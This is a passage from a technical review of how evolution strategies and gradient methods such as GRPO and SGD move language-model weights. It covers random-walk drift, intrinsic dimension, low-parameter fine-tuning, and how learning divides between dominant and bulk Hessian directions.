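Random vectors in four billion dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, and each has a squared length very close to d. By Pythagoras, the squared length of a step is therefore close to (α²/N²) × Σ Z_i² × d, which is α²d/N again. This calculation doesn't assume that the scores are unrelated to the weights.

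The reward has little effect on the total distance, even though it could make successive steps reinforce or oppose one another. Because standardised scores have a variance of 1, the expected step has a length of at most α, or 0.00075, on any landscape, while the actual step is 8.7 units long. Even if the reward pulled the model straight back towards its starting point for all 500 steps, the squared distance would be only about 0.3 percent less than predicted.

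The distance is therefore weak evidence that the landscape is flat, and accuracy is better evidence. After its first task, the ES model had drifted 87 units in mostly random directions, yet it had become much better at Countdown. If many of those directions had mattered to the task, the drift would have ruined its accuracy.

The same limit helps interpret the small mismatches in the 500-step runs, where the squared distance grew 3.6 percent more slowly than predicted in Qwen and 2.4 percent faster in Llama. Hoy and colleagues suggest that curvature could slow the growth and a steady uphill pull could speed it up, but they don't settle on either explanation. Both effects appear too weak to account for the mismatches. The 3.6 percent figure also can't be read as the share of Qwen's dimensions that matter to the task, because the same reading would give Llama more flat directions than parameters.

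The way the code standardises scores does not seem to explain Qwen's shortfall. If the code calculated the variance by dividing by N − 1 instead of N, Σ Z_i² would be 29 rather than 30, and the distance would grow at 29/30, or 96.7 percent, of the predicted rate, which is close to Qwen's measured 96.4 percent. But Hoy and colleagues state that their code divides by N, and dividing by N − 1 would not explain Llama's excess. The shortfall is also specific to the longer run, since Qwen's squared distances in the four-task run were between 99 and 101 percent of the prediction.

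Rounding is a more plausible cause, because storing weights with limited precision erases some small changes and enlarges others. One of Qwen's parameter vectors didn't change at all in 500 steps, as would happen if rounding erased every update to it. However, the paper doesn't isolate the cause.

That vector belongs to the normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network. The random-walk formula often fails in these layers. Each of the main normalization vectors in Llama has 3,072 entries, so random drift over 100 steps should move it only about 0.08 units, which is close to the largest possible signal of 0.075. When the drift is this small, the reward can limit it. Most of Llama's normalization vectors moved quickly at first and then levelled off, much as x and y do in the toy model. They reached 90 percent of their final squared distance by about step 130. Qwen's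 pattern was less consistent, and many of its normalization vectors moved further than predicted.

### Two nearly perpendicular updates

The cosine between the ES and GRPO updates was 0.0001 after training on Countdown and 0.00027 by the end of the fourth task, so the updates were nearly perpendicular at both points.

The measured cosines are close to zero but larger than chance would produce. The cosine between a random vector and any fixed one in this space is typically about 1/√d, or 0.000016. The measured values are 6 and 17 times as large, and all are positive. ES and GRPO therefore seem to share some movement, though it is a tiny part of the ES update.

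The two updates share much less than the bowl model predicts. In that model, both methods end at the bottom of the bowl along every curved direction, so the ES update should equal the gradient-based update plus diffusion. The cosine between the two updates would be the ratio of their lengths, 1.00/87.3, or about 0.011. The measured cosine is roughly a hundred times smaller. GRPO moved the weights by 1 unit, and ES moved them only 0.009 units in the same direction.

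Hoy and colleagues compare the measurements with a different estimate, √(r/d), which matches if r, the number of directions with curvature, is about 100. But they have no independent measurement of r, and the estimate omits constants that can be calculated from the known lengths of the updates. The discrepancy suggests that the two methods improved the model in different ways, or that much of GRPO's movement wasn't needed for the task.

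The researchers also tested models on the straight line between the two solutions. They mixed the ES and GRPO weights in proportions of 25:75, 50:50 and 75:25, and measured accuracy on every task. Accuracy changed smoothly along the line, with no barrier (a stretch of poor performance between the two solutions), and the mixtures often did as well as the models at either end or better.

The absence of a barrier is consistent with the theory that the two solutions differ mainly along flat directions, but it doesn't require flat directions, because a straight line between two low points of any bowl-shaped loss never rises above the higher point. The result shows more directly that the loss is roughly bowl-shaped in the region containing both solutions for these tasks, at least at the three points tested.

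The researchers also measured accuracy at various distances from the original model along each update's direction. Along the GRPO direction, accuracy on the trained task rose to its final level within about a unit, then fell quickly past the trained solution. Along the ES direction, it rose gradually over tens of units. This makes sense if the ES update is mostly diffusion, because going halfway along it covers 44 units but delivers only half of a very small signal. On tests unrelated to the training tasks, moving along the ES direction hurt performance about as much as moving in random directions, and moving along the GRPO direction hurt it more per unit of distance.

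### Density, and distances in other studies

Diffusion changes nearly every weight. Hoy and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. By that test, GRPO left about 88 percent of the weights unchanged throughout the four tasks, while ES left 2 to 4 percent. The updates also differed in stable rank, which is low when a few directions dominate a matrix. The average stable rank for the attention and feed-forward matrices was between 60 and 103 under GRPO and about 1,100 under ES.

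The difference in sparsity partly reflects the difference in update length. An evenly spread update of length 1 changes each weight by only 0.000016, barely above the threshold. Pure noise of the same length as the GRPO update would leave 47 percent of the weights "unchanged" by this test. GRPO's 88 percent is well above that, so its changes are unevenly distributed, but comparing it with 2 to 4 percent exaggerates how uneven they are.

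Abdi and colleagues found an even larger gap in distance. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 200 Countdown examples, also with a population of 30. After 500 steps, the ES model was about 1,000 times as far from its starting point as the GRPO model was. GRPO left around 95 percent of the weights unchanged to within 0.000001, while ES changed most of the weights in every part of the network. The ES updates were sparsest in the normalization layers.

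The longer run explains little of the difference between 87 and 1,000. According to the formula, with the same step size and population, a 1.5-billion-parameter model should drift only about 1.4 times as far in 500 steps as a 4-billion-parameter model does in 100. Most of the difference must come from the step sizes the two teams chose for ES, or from how far GRPO moved the weights in each study.

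Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a smaller and steadier ratio in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. They trained four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using a population of 32 for ES and about the same amount of computation for each method. ES moved the weights by 1.9 to 4.2 percent of their original norm, and GRPO moved them by 0.05 to 0.10 percent. The ES distance was 41 to 44 times the GRPO distance in all four models. The ratio ranges from 41 to 1,000 between studies, so it depends heavily on the training settings.

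Ba and colleagues also tested how much of the drift was necessary by resetting the smallest changes to zero. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they undid every change of 0.0015 or less, 93 percent of the nonzero changes, and accuracy on the training task stayed broadly stable. This supports the view that most of the drift is irrelevant to the task.

They describe the remaining 7 percent as a sparse subset responsible for the gains, but the distribution of sizes is about what a random walk would produce. The largest 7 percent of changes accounted for 37 percent of the update's squared length, and the largest 7 percent of draws from a bell curve account for 35 percent of theirs. Even if the useful signal were spread evenly over all the weights, keeping the largest changes would preserve about a third of it, because a weight is more likely to have moved far if the signal and the noise pushed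 it the same way. After trimming, the update was still 27 times as long as GRPO's.

The largest changes are harder to explain as a random walk, because a random walk should move every weight by the same typical amount. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 72 of the 100 largest changes were in the normalization layers, which contain only a tiny share of the parameters. The reward may have consistently pushed those weights in the same direction. Rounding may also have contributed, since the largest change was exactly 3/256 and normalization weights are often large enough to be stored in coarse steps.

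### A difference in variance

Ba and colleagues set out the standard result that an ES step, before standardisation, is on average proportional to the gradient of a smoothed reward. The smoothed reward at θ is the average reward of all the models that random noise of scale σ could produce from θ. This average step has no component along directions in which the smoothed reward is flat. The drift appears because each actual step averages over only 30 random perturbations.

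A larger sample would reduce it. For the 100-step distance in Hoy and colleagues' model to fall from 87 to 1, the formula requires

N = 0.00075² × 100 × 4.02 billion ≈ 226,000

With 200 prompts per copy, each step would need about 45 million answers instead of 6,000. Even then, most of the movement would be diffusion, since the signal is at most 0.075 units long. Shrinking the diffusion to the length of the largest possible signal would take a population of d/T, or 40 million copies.

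The alternative is to search fewer dimensions. In *HYPER-ES*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prove that when a model has a very large number of parameters, even the best-aligned member of a practical population is almost perpendicular to any given useful direction. For 30 random vectors in four billion dimensions, the smallest angle to that direction would be about 89.998 degrees. They therefore use gradients to find promising directions first. For Qwen2.5 models, they run GRPO for seven steps on each of ten subsets of the training data, producing ten small updates. A form of ES then searches for the best way to combine these updates, layer by layer. For a model with half a billion parameters, this reduces the search to 960 numbers.

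Their method outperformed GRPO with LoRA by up to 1 percent, with about 10 percent fewer gradient updates. They conclude that searching all the parameters directly is ineffective and unstable. But their geometric argument applies equally to Hoy and colleagues' runs, where the perturbations were just as close to perpendicular and ES still matched GRPO on most tasks. Poor alignment therefore explains why the model drifts but doesn't by itself prevent it from learning.

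Variance may not be the only difference between the two methods. Even with an unlimited population, they might move the weights in different directions, because the smoothed reward can slope differently from the reward itself. GRPO measures the slope at the model's current position, while ES measures the average slope over a wide region around it. With σ = 0.0015 and four billion parameters, each copy is about 95 units from the current model, which is further than the model travels in its first 100 steps and nearly a hundred times the length of GRPO's whole update on Countdown.

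## Why random search can still improve a large model

ES learns from about 30 scores per step, which is very little information about billions of weights. The usual explanation for its success is that a pretrained model needs only a few adjustments to improve at a task, and that a huge number of different weight changes would produce them. Researchers had evidence for part of this explanation years before anyone applied ES to a large language model.

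### How many numbers a task needs

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) begins with a toy model that has 1,000 parameters. The first hundred must add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. The loss depends only on these ten sums, so from any solution the parameters can move in 990 perpendicular directions without changing the loss. The problem's intrinsic dimension is therefore ten.

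Nobody can count the constraints in a real network, so the researchers estimated their number by training networks in random subspaces. They set

θ = θ₀ + Pv

where θ₀ is the starting point, P is a fixed random matrix with d columns, and v is a list of d numbers. Training can change only v. In three dimensions, a random line almost always crosses a given plane but misses a given line. Similarly, a random d-dimensional subspace almost always crosses a flat set of solutions if d is at least the number of constraints. The researchers increased d until training succeeded. Their main measure, d90, is the smallest d that gives at least 90 percent of the performance of ordinary training.

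A network for recognising handwritten digits had 199,210 parameters but a d90 of only about 750. Across 20 such networks of different widths and depths, the number of parameters varied by a factor of 24 but d90 by only 1.33, so the extra parameters mostly added directions that didn't matter.

*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) measured d90 for pretrained models. RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of parameters, needed 207 numbers to learn to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases, and 774 to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. BERT-Base, a smaller and older model, needed 1,608 and 8,030 on the same tasks. The d90 of a RoBERTa model pretrained from scratch fell steadily during pretraining. Larger models also tended to have a lower d90, so pretraining and size both seem to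 make a new task simpler to learn.

The 90 percent threshold is lenient for yes-or-no questions. If ordinary training reaches 85 percent accuracy, the target is 76.5 percent. Guessing gives 50 percent on a balanced test, so training in the subspace needs to achieve only about three quarters of ordinary training's improvement over guessing.

Both teams' results show that good solutions are plentiful enough that a small random subspace of the parameters contains some. But the teams used gradients to find the solutions within each subspace, so the results don't show that random trials can find them. They also don't show that ordinary fine-tuning stays in a small subspace.

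### Thirteen trained parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of trained values much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the two largest components of each weight matrix's singular value decomposition and learns how to recombine them. A short list of trained numbers controls the recombination through fixed random matrices, and many weight matrices can share the same list.

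Training 13 parameters with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, from 76 to 91 percent. With 120 parameters, it reached 95 percent. SFT reached only 83 percent with 13 parameters and 84 percent with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT needs more capacity because its loss trains the model to reproduce every detail of an example answer, including details that don't affect whether the answer is correct. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information per answer, but all of that information is about the task.

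The 13 parameters still change a very large number of weights, because each one controls a dense pattern of changes across many matrices. The update therefore isn't sparse, even though it lies in a 13-dimensional subspace and has low rank in every matrix.

The TinyLoRA result is not a d90 measurement, because the method builds its directions from the model's own weight matrices, which may give it a large advantage over a random subspace. The model may also have had little to learn. Morris and colleagues suggest it already had the knowledge to solve the problems and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

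The size of the gain also depends on the evaluation. A second set of runs used harder training problems and took baseline scores from earlier work. In these runs, training 13 parameters raised the model's GSM8K score only from 88.2 to 91.8 percent, but raised its average over six mathematics tests, some of them much harder, from 40.3 to 50.1 percent. The second gain is about two thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion parameters, so training a few parameters can do more than restore performance on easy problems.

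### A few curved directions

Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, use a similar idea to explain ES. They suppose that the reward depends mainly on a few high-curvature directions, and that the number of these directions doesn't grow in proportion to the size of the model. Whether a random perturbation helps then depends only on its components along those directions. In the simplest case, the reward rises steadily along one direction and doesn't change along any other. Half of all random perturbations then increase the reward, however many parameters the model has.

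To test this, they made 240 random perturbations of each of four Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and scored them on mathematics, science and commonsense questions. They then calculated the average improvement from choosing the best of N perturbations. For every model size, the improvement grew quickly with N, then levelled off at around N = 30 to 40.

The levelling off is weak evidence about the landscape, because the best of N draws from any bell curve also improves more slowly as N grows. On average, it lies 1.2 standard deviations above the mean for N = 5, 2.0 for N = 30 and 2.2 for N = 50. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such diminishing returns are generic. A more informative result is that, with small enough perturbations, the best of 30 improved on the original at every model size. However, the researchers chose and scored the best perturbation on the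 same 320 prompts, so some of the improvement may be luck with those prompts.

Evidence about curvature itself is more limited. The Hessian of the smoothed reward was estimated only for the mathematics task, where the estimated curvature was concentrated in fewer directions in larger models.

Their account may also explain why the reward can fall as training continues. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 problems with fixed settings, the reward rose, peaked and then fell, under both ES and GRPO. In their model, the strongly curved directions approach their best values early, while noise keeps building up along weakly curved ones, like the parameter q in the earlier toy loss. On Countdown, larger ES populations delayed the decline and made it smaller, as this explanation predicts. Movement along a perfectly flat direction would not change the reward, so if the explanation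 is right, some of the drift in ES affects performance on the task.

### Improving when every copy is worse

ES can keep improving a model when few or none of its perturbed copies score higher, so it can't rely on finding better copies and moving towards them. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) tracked what share of the copies scored higher than the current model, which they call the parent. The share was substantial early in training. Partway through, it fell to zero or close to it, yet the parent kept improving. This happened with 7-billion-parameter models on Sudoku and Countdown, and with a 60,000-parameter network learning to recognise digits.

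Random search can improve a model even when every copy scores worse than the parent. Suppose the parent scores 80 and two copies score 60 and 64. The update uses only the copies' scores, so the step still points towards the better copy's random vector and away from the worse one's. If the difference between the copies reflects the slope of the reward, a small enough step in that direction raises the parent's score above 80.

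If the slope is steady and luck plays no part in the scores, each copy's standardised score Z_i is approximately u_i, the uphill component of its random vector. The useful, uphill part of the step is then (α/N) Σ u_i², which averages α because each u_i² averages 1. The sideways part is one step of the random walk, with a typical length of α√((d − 1)/N).

With d = 7 billion and N = 30, the ratio of irrelevant to useful movement in each step is √((d − 1)/N), or about 15,000. An unlucky draw would make the ratio worse by shrinking the uphill part. Over 500 steps up a constant slope, the ratio would fall to about 680.

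Averaging reduces the sideways movement but not the uphill movement. The table applies the formulas to Dailey and colleagues' settings (α = 0.0005, noise scale σ = 0.001 and 30 copies), again ignoring luck. The last column shows the average reward lost to curvature, which is proportional to the squared length of the movement, scaled so that the loss from an ES step is 1.

| Movement away from the parent | Length | Average uphill movement | Loss from curvature |
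|---|---|---|---|
| To a random copy | 84 | 0 | 120 |
| To the best of 30 copies | 84 | 0.0020 | 120 |
| Towards the best copy, for the length of an ES step | 7.6 | 0.00019 | 1 |
| An ES step | 7.6 | 0.0005 | 1 |

The ES step moves a quarter as far along the gradient as the best copy does, but curvature reduces its score only 1/120 as much. The step can therefore improve on the parent even when the best copy scores below the parent.

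All the copies are almost exactly the same distance from the parent, so if the curvature is spread over enough directions, it lowers their scores by about the same amount. Standardising the scores removes this shared loss. With only two or three curved directions, the losses would vary too much for this to work. By Dailey and colleagues' formulas, the copies' average score can be three standard deviations below the parent's only if the reward curves in the equivalent of at least 18 equally curved directions. The gap reached several standard deviations in their Sudoku run, so more than a handful of directions matter, though the number may still be tiny compared with seven billion.

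### Testing the explanation

Dailey and colleagues tested whether the scores of bad copies contain useful information. They took models from different stages of training and scored 300 random directions at several distances from each. Larger perturbations lowered the average score and widened the spread. But a direction that scored relatively well at a large distance also tended to score relatively well at a small one. The correlations weakened as the gap between the two distances grew, but most remained positive.

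They also trained a model by following only the best of the 30 directions at each step, shortened to the usual length of an ES step. This model improved, but less than with ordinary ES, as expected from the table, where the best direction has only about 37 percent of the ES step's uphill movement at the same length.

In another test, more copies beat the parent on Sudoku with a perturbation size σ of 0.0001 or 0.00025 than with 0.001, but training made much less progress. This seems to be because the reward is jagged at small scales. Tiny changes to the weights alter individual answers, so accuracy along a line through weight space jumps up and down over distances much shorter than the usual perturbation. Small perturbations mostly reflect these jumps, and very large ones no longer reflect the slope at the parent, so an intermediate size works best.

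These experiments are strong evidence that ES doesn't need to find copies better than the parent, though such copies may still help at the beginning, when there are many of them. Both detailed language-model runs used all 800 training problems at every step. This makes the paradox especially clear, because with smaller batches some copies can beat the parent by luck.

### Why 30 copies can be enough

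For a bowl-shaped reward, the average improvement from one ES step is approximately

α‖g‖√s − (α²/2N) tr Q

where ‖g‖ is the steepness of the slope, s is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the slope, and tr Q is the sum of the downward curvatures in all directions. The first term is the gain from moving uphill and the second is the loss from moving sideways.

Only the second term depends on N. Once the population is large enough to make that term small, adding copies barely helps. Dailey and colleagues confirmed this on Sudoku by drawing many independent steps at each population size. The average improvement rose with N and levelled off at about N = 30, although the steps kept getting shorter.

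The number of parameters affects the loss only through tr Q, and flat directions add nothing to it. Malladi and colleagues proved a related result in 2023 for MeZO, a noise-driven method that compares two copies of the model with opposite perturbations at each step. In their theorem, the number of steps needed grows with the Hessian's effective rank, which is the sum of the curvatures divided by the largest one, rather than with the number of parameters, as in older theory. A loss with curvatures of 4, 1 and 0 has an effective rank of 1.25, and adding a billion flat parameters would not change that. The theorem assumes that the effective rank is low near the current weights, so it explains the success of random search only to the extent that this is true of language models.

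The step is still an extremely poor estimate of the gradient. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that, on a constant slope, the expected squared error for one weight matrix is (number of weights + 1)/N times the squared length of the gradient. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and 30 random directions, the typical error is about 750 times as long as the gradient. ES can tolerate this error because most of it lies in directions where moving the weights raises the loss only slightly.

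Right-or-wrong rewards set a separate minimum population size. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers pairs of copies with opposite perturbations. A pair provides no information if both copies get the same score. If a share q of pairs tie, the chance that all N pairs tie is qᴺ. If 90 percent of pairs tie, it takes 29 pairs to bring this chance below 5 percent. The required number of pairs depends on the task and batch size, and the formula doesn't include the number of parameters.

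### How common better models are

*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) studied the region around the pretrained weights, where fine-tuning starts. It defines solution density as the probability that a random perturbation of those weights improves the model's score by at least a chosen margin. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, solution density rose steadily with model size. Gan and Isola describe the large models as surrounded by a thicket of improved versions.

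Most of these versions are specialised. The researchers scored 500 perturbations on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. The perturbations that helped most with one task tended to lower scores on others, and this specialisation also increased with model size.

Pretraining on varied data seems to create the thicket of better-performing networks near the pretrained weights. In a small experiment, Gan and Isola trained a network to continue several kinds of curves, then randomly perturbed its weights and tested the resulting networks on a straight line. Some continued the line much better than the original. Without pretraining, small perturbations hardly changed the network's output. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already so good at the test that it had no room to improve.

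RandOpt, designed to test how far guessing could go, tries thousands of random perturbations of the model's weights, keeps the best 50 resulting models and takes a majority vote among their answers. It matched or beat GRPO and ES in most comparisons that gave each method equal computation for training. Much of this advantage came from the vote, and RandOpt was substantially less effective with only the single best model. GRPO usually had only one answer per question in the main comparison. When the GRPO and ES models also used voting in one comparison on Countdown, their accuracy rose to about 79 percent.

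Many of the improvements were also shallow. On GSM8K, RandOpt gained 19.0 percentage points by putting correct answers into the required format and 12.3 points by correcting wrong ones. A dense thicket of better-scoring models therefore consists partly of models that format answers better, which could be much easier to find than models that reason better.

The thicket and the paradox are compatible because ES can start in a region full of better models and continue after leaving it. When Dailey and colleagues perturbed the pretrained model, larger perturbations hardly changed the average reward but increased the spread of rewards, so some copies were better than the original. After 100 steps of training, larger perturbations consistently lowered the reward.

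Ba and colleagues tested whether larger models need fewer copies. After 300 steps on GSM8K, a 0.5-billion-parameter model needed 32 copies to come within 0.01 of the reward it reached with 64, while models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters needed 16. This fits the idea that density rises with model size, but the larger models' rewards were around 0.84 and 0.90, which left less room for population size to make a difference.

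### Cancelling the small changes

In their other test, Ba and colleagues cancelled the smallest changes in four ES-trained models. Accuracy on the training task stayed broadly stable until they had cancelled a very large share of the changes. Llama provides better evidence than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that the large changes were responsible for a gain, because ES had raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.7 to 81.6 percent. Qwen's accuracy had slipped from 91.8 to 91.0 percent, so its stability shows only that cancelling the small changes did no harm.

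Ba and colleagues propose that the surviving weights define a subspace that approximately preserves performance, and that such subspaces help explain why ES works in large models. They call this structure "post-hoc" because they identified it from the finished update. Li and colleagues likewise distinguish pruning, which finds a subspace after training by removing weights from the network, from their own method, which fixes one before training starts.

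The distinction matters because the largest changes contain a disproportionate share of the useful movement even when no weight is special. If the reward pushed every weight equally, the largest 7 percent of the changes would still contain about a third of the useful movement, while a random 7 percent would contain only 7 percent. A third could be enough to retain most of the accuracy, particularly if accuracy levels off as useful movement accumulates. Cancelling the other changes also removes most of the drift.

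The sizes of the changes also match a random walk at a higher threshold of 0.002. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the largest 1.9 percent of the changes account for 15 percent of the update's squared length, close to the 14 percent that would be expected from pure bell-curve noise. The thresholding results are therefore only weak evidence that the task depends on a particular small set of weights.

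A second training run with fresh random noise would be a better test. Researchers could let ES change only the weights that changed most in the first run, and compare the result with a run restricted to an equal number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers. They could also train without restrictions and check whether the same weights change most. If drift alone determines which weights change most, only about 7 percent of the most-changed weights would be the same in both runs.

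## Whether gradient descent learns along the steepest curvature

Direct tests in small networks contradict a popular explanation of gradient-based training, that a network learns by moving along the few directions in which the loss curves most. The gradient points mostly along those directions, but after the first few steps, moving along them hardly lowers the loss. The popular explanation resembles Liang and colleagues' account of why ES succeeds, which supposes that a task depends mainly on a few high-curvature directions.

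### The tiny subspace

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) introduced the idea that gradient descent learns along the steepest curvature in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*. They mostly studied small networks that classify images. With k classes, the Hessian of such a network typically has about k eigenvalues much larger than the rest. The eigenvectors for these large eigenvalues span what researchers now call the dominant subspace. The bulk subspace contains every direction perpendicular to it.

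Gur-Ari and colleagues trained networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. They measured what share of the gradient's squared length lay in the dominant subspace. The share started small but came close to 100 percent early in training. One network, which recognised handwritten digits, had about 90,000 parameters and a dominant subspace of ten dimensions, so a random vector would have about 0.01 percent of its squared length there.

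The dominant subspace also changed slowly. After about 100 steps, it overlapped substantially with the dominant subspace measured much later in training. The space spanned by the next ten eigenvectors changed quickly.

From these two findings, the researchers inferred that learning may happen in a tiny, slowly changing subspace. Under a linear approximation of the loss, a gradient step lowers the loss by η‖g‖², where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient. If nearly all of ‖g‖² comes from the dominant subspace, a step that keeps only that part of the gradient should lower the loss by nearly as much. They noted that this reasoning assumes the linear approximation is valid.

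*Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix* (Liao and Kyrillidis, 2026) helps explain why the number of dominant directions is so close to the number of classes. Liao and Kyrillidis calculated the average gradient for each of ten classes and subtracted the overall average from each. The ten differences cancel out when added with the right weights, so they span only nine dimensions. In small image networks, this nine-dimensional space almost coincided with the space spanned by the top nine Hessian eigenvectors.

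They also found an exception to the stability result. A subspace can look stable just because the weights have hardly moved, so they divided the change in the subspace by the distance the weights had moved. By this measure, the nine-dimensional subspace was stable in two networks but not in a third, even though the usual overlap measure stayed close to 1 in all three.

### Training with part of the gradient

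Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested the inference in *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?* by removing part of each step. They trained one network on 5,000 images of digits, another on 5,000 small colour photographs, and a small transformer on 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Once the gradient lay mostly in the dominant subspace, they continued training in two versions, one that kept only the dominant part of each step and one that kept only the bulk part.

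The loss stopped falling when the steps used only the dominant part of the gradient, but it fell as fast as in ordinary training when they used only the bulk part. The researchers switched methods when the dominant part made up 95 percent of the gradient's length, or about 90 percent of its squared length, so the bulk-only steps kept about a tenth of the squared length.

The networks still had much to learn at that point. Training accuracy was about 53 percent for the photograph network and about 69 percent for the transformer.

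Random batches caused the alignment. When Song and colleagues computed each step from all the training data instead, the gradient almost immediately left the dominant subspace, and it returned when they switched back. With small learning rates, the two methods still followed nearly the same path through weight space. Large learning rates could produce the alignment even without random batches, because they make the weights overshoot along the most curved directions. The part of the step in the dominant subspace was useless in that case too.

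### Across the valley and along it

How can most of the gradient be useless? Song and colleagues illustrate the answer with a loss that has two parameters:

L = ½(1000x² + y²)

This is a narrow valley. Its walls rise steeply in the x direction, and its floor slopes gently along y towards the lowest point at zero. The training data consist of two halves. One has the loss L + 100xy and the other L − 100xy, and each SGD step uses one of them at random. With a learning rate of 0.0001, a step gives

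x ← 0.9x ∓ 0.01y

y ← 0.9999y ∓ 0.01x

The first term in each line pulls the parameter towards zero, and the second is random. The pull on x is a thousand times as strong as the pull on y, but the random term keeps moving x away from the valley floor. When y is 1, x settles at a typical distance of 0.023 from zero. The gradient of L there is about (23, 1), so more than 99 percent of its squared length comes from the x component, which points across the valley.

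According to the first-order formula, moving down the slope along x should lower the loss by about 0.053 per step on average. But the random noise and the curvature together raise it by the same amount, so moving along x makes no lasting progress. Moving along y lowers the loss by only 0.0001 per step, but these decreases accumulate. Gur-Ari and colleagues include the decrease from the slope in their argument but leave out the increase from the curvature.

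The table shows the result of 7,000 steps from y = 1, after x has settled. The average loss at the start is 0.76.

| Steps used | Final y | Average final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Only the x part | 1 | 0.76 |
| Only the y part | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Gradient descent on all the data | 0.50 | 0.12 |

In the toy model, using only the y part of the update keeps x fixed partway up a wall, so this version does worse than ordinary SGD. Song and colleagues' networks did better in this respect.

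The valley also shows why a single gradient is a poor guide to the whole weight update. At the start, x typically moves about 0.01 in one step, while y drifts steadily by about a hundredth of that. After 7,000 steps, y has moved 0.5 and x is about 0.03 from where it began. So Δθ can lie mostly in the bulk subspace even if almost every gradient lies mostly in the dominant subspace.

In *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed bowl-shaped losses with many dimensions. They proved that if the dominant curvatures are sufficiently larger than the others, there is a range of learning rates at which steps along only the dominant directions raise the loss, while steps along only the bulk directions lower it. In the toy valley, with x at its typical distance, this range runs from 0.0001 to about 0.3. Part of their theory assumes that the dominant directions make up a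 fixed share of all dimensions, but experiments find only a handful of them.

### Later tests

Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, repeated the two kinds of restricted training on small image networks. Dominant-only steps helped very early in training. When the researchers switched to them at step 30, the loss kept falling until about step 50 and then stalled.

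In their experiments, training with only the bulk part of the gradient from the start often matched ordinary SGD, but it frequently diverged at larger learning rates. The largest curvatures kept growing during bulk-only training, whereas they levelled off under SGD. The dominant part seems to keep the weights out of increasingly curved regions, even though it contributes little directly to lowering the loss. When the researchers scaled the two parts separately, increasing the bulk part lowered the training loss, but accuracy on new images was best when the dominant part was relatively larger.

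*Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) reports the same contrast when several computers share the training. In local SGD, each computer takes a few steps on its own data, then they all average their weights. With four computers and five steps between averages, training stalled when it kept only the dominant part of the averaged step, but closely matched ordinary local SGD when it kept only the bulk part. This held for two image networks and a two-layer transformer that classified film reviews.

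The copies start each round with identical weights, so their differences at the end come from the random choice of examples. These differences were concentrated along highly curved directions. With moderate learning rates, curvature shrinks them, so the random part of the gradient must be larger in those directions. Unlike the drift in ES, much of SGD's random movement is therefore in directions where curvature soon pulls the weights back.

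### Evidence from language models

Most of the experiments above used small image classifiers, and the transformers they used chose between only two answers. The best evidence from language models comes from *BSFA* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which scaled the two parts of each step separately instead of removing one. The first test used a two-million-parameter transformer that classified film reviews. Tripling the bulk part made training much faster. Changing the size of the dominant part hardly affected the speed, but making it larger caused more spikes in the loss. Tripling both parts made training diverge.

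The researchers then trained language models with 72 million and 134 million parameters from scratch. Shrinking the dominant part and enlarging the bulk part made training about twice as fast as with AdamW alone. Calculating Hessian eigenvectors would have required too much computation, so they estimated the dominant subspace from the directions in which recent updates varied most. On the small transformer, this estimate agreed closely with the Hessian calculation.

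There is also some evidence that the alignment itself occurs in language models. *Accelerating LLM Pre-Training through Flat-Direction Dynamics Enhancement* (2026) reports that in a toy version of Llama 2, the top few Hessian directions within a block of weights lay mostly inside a space with slightly more dimensions, calculated from the gradient.

These experiments don't establish what happens when someone fine-tunes a large pretrained model. It isn't obvious how many directions to call dominant in a language model, since it chooses among a whole vocabulary of tokens. Zhou and colleagues suggest the largest few tens of eigenvalues. The experiments also don't contradict the argument that gradient steps don't move the weights along perfectly flat directions. They show that directions with weak curvature can matter a great deal to learning, so the relevant subspace may be much larger than the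 dominant one.

### Directions that training leaves alone

*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) concerns a different "bulk", though its findings seem at first to contradict these results. It examines how a small change to a network's starting weights affects its final weights. The training Jacobian is the matrix of these effects, and each of its singular values is how much training magnifies or shrinks a change in one direction. A value of 1 means that the change keeps its original size.

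Their main network recognised handwritten digits and had only 4,810 parameters. About 3,000 of the singular values were extremely close to 1, and a change along one of the corresponding directions came through training almost unaltered. The researchers call the space of these directions the bulk. About 500 other values were well above 1, and about 750 were below 1.

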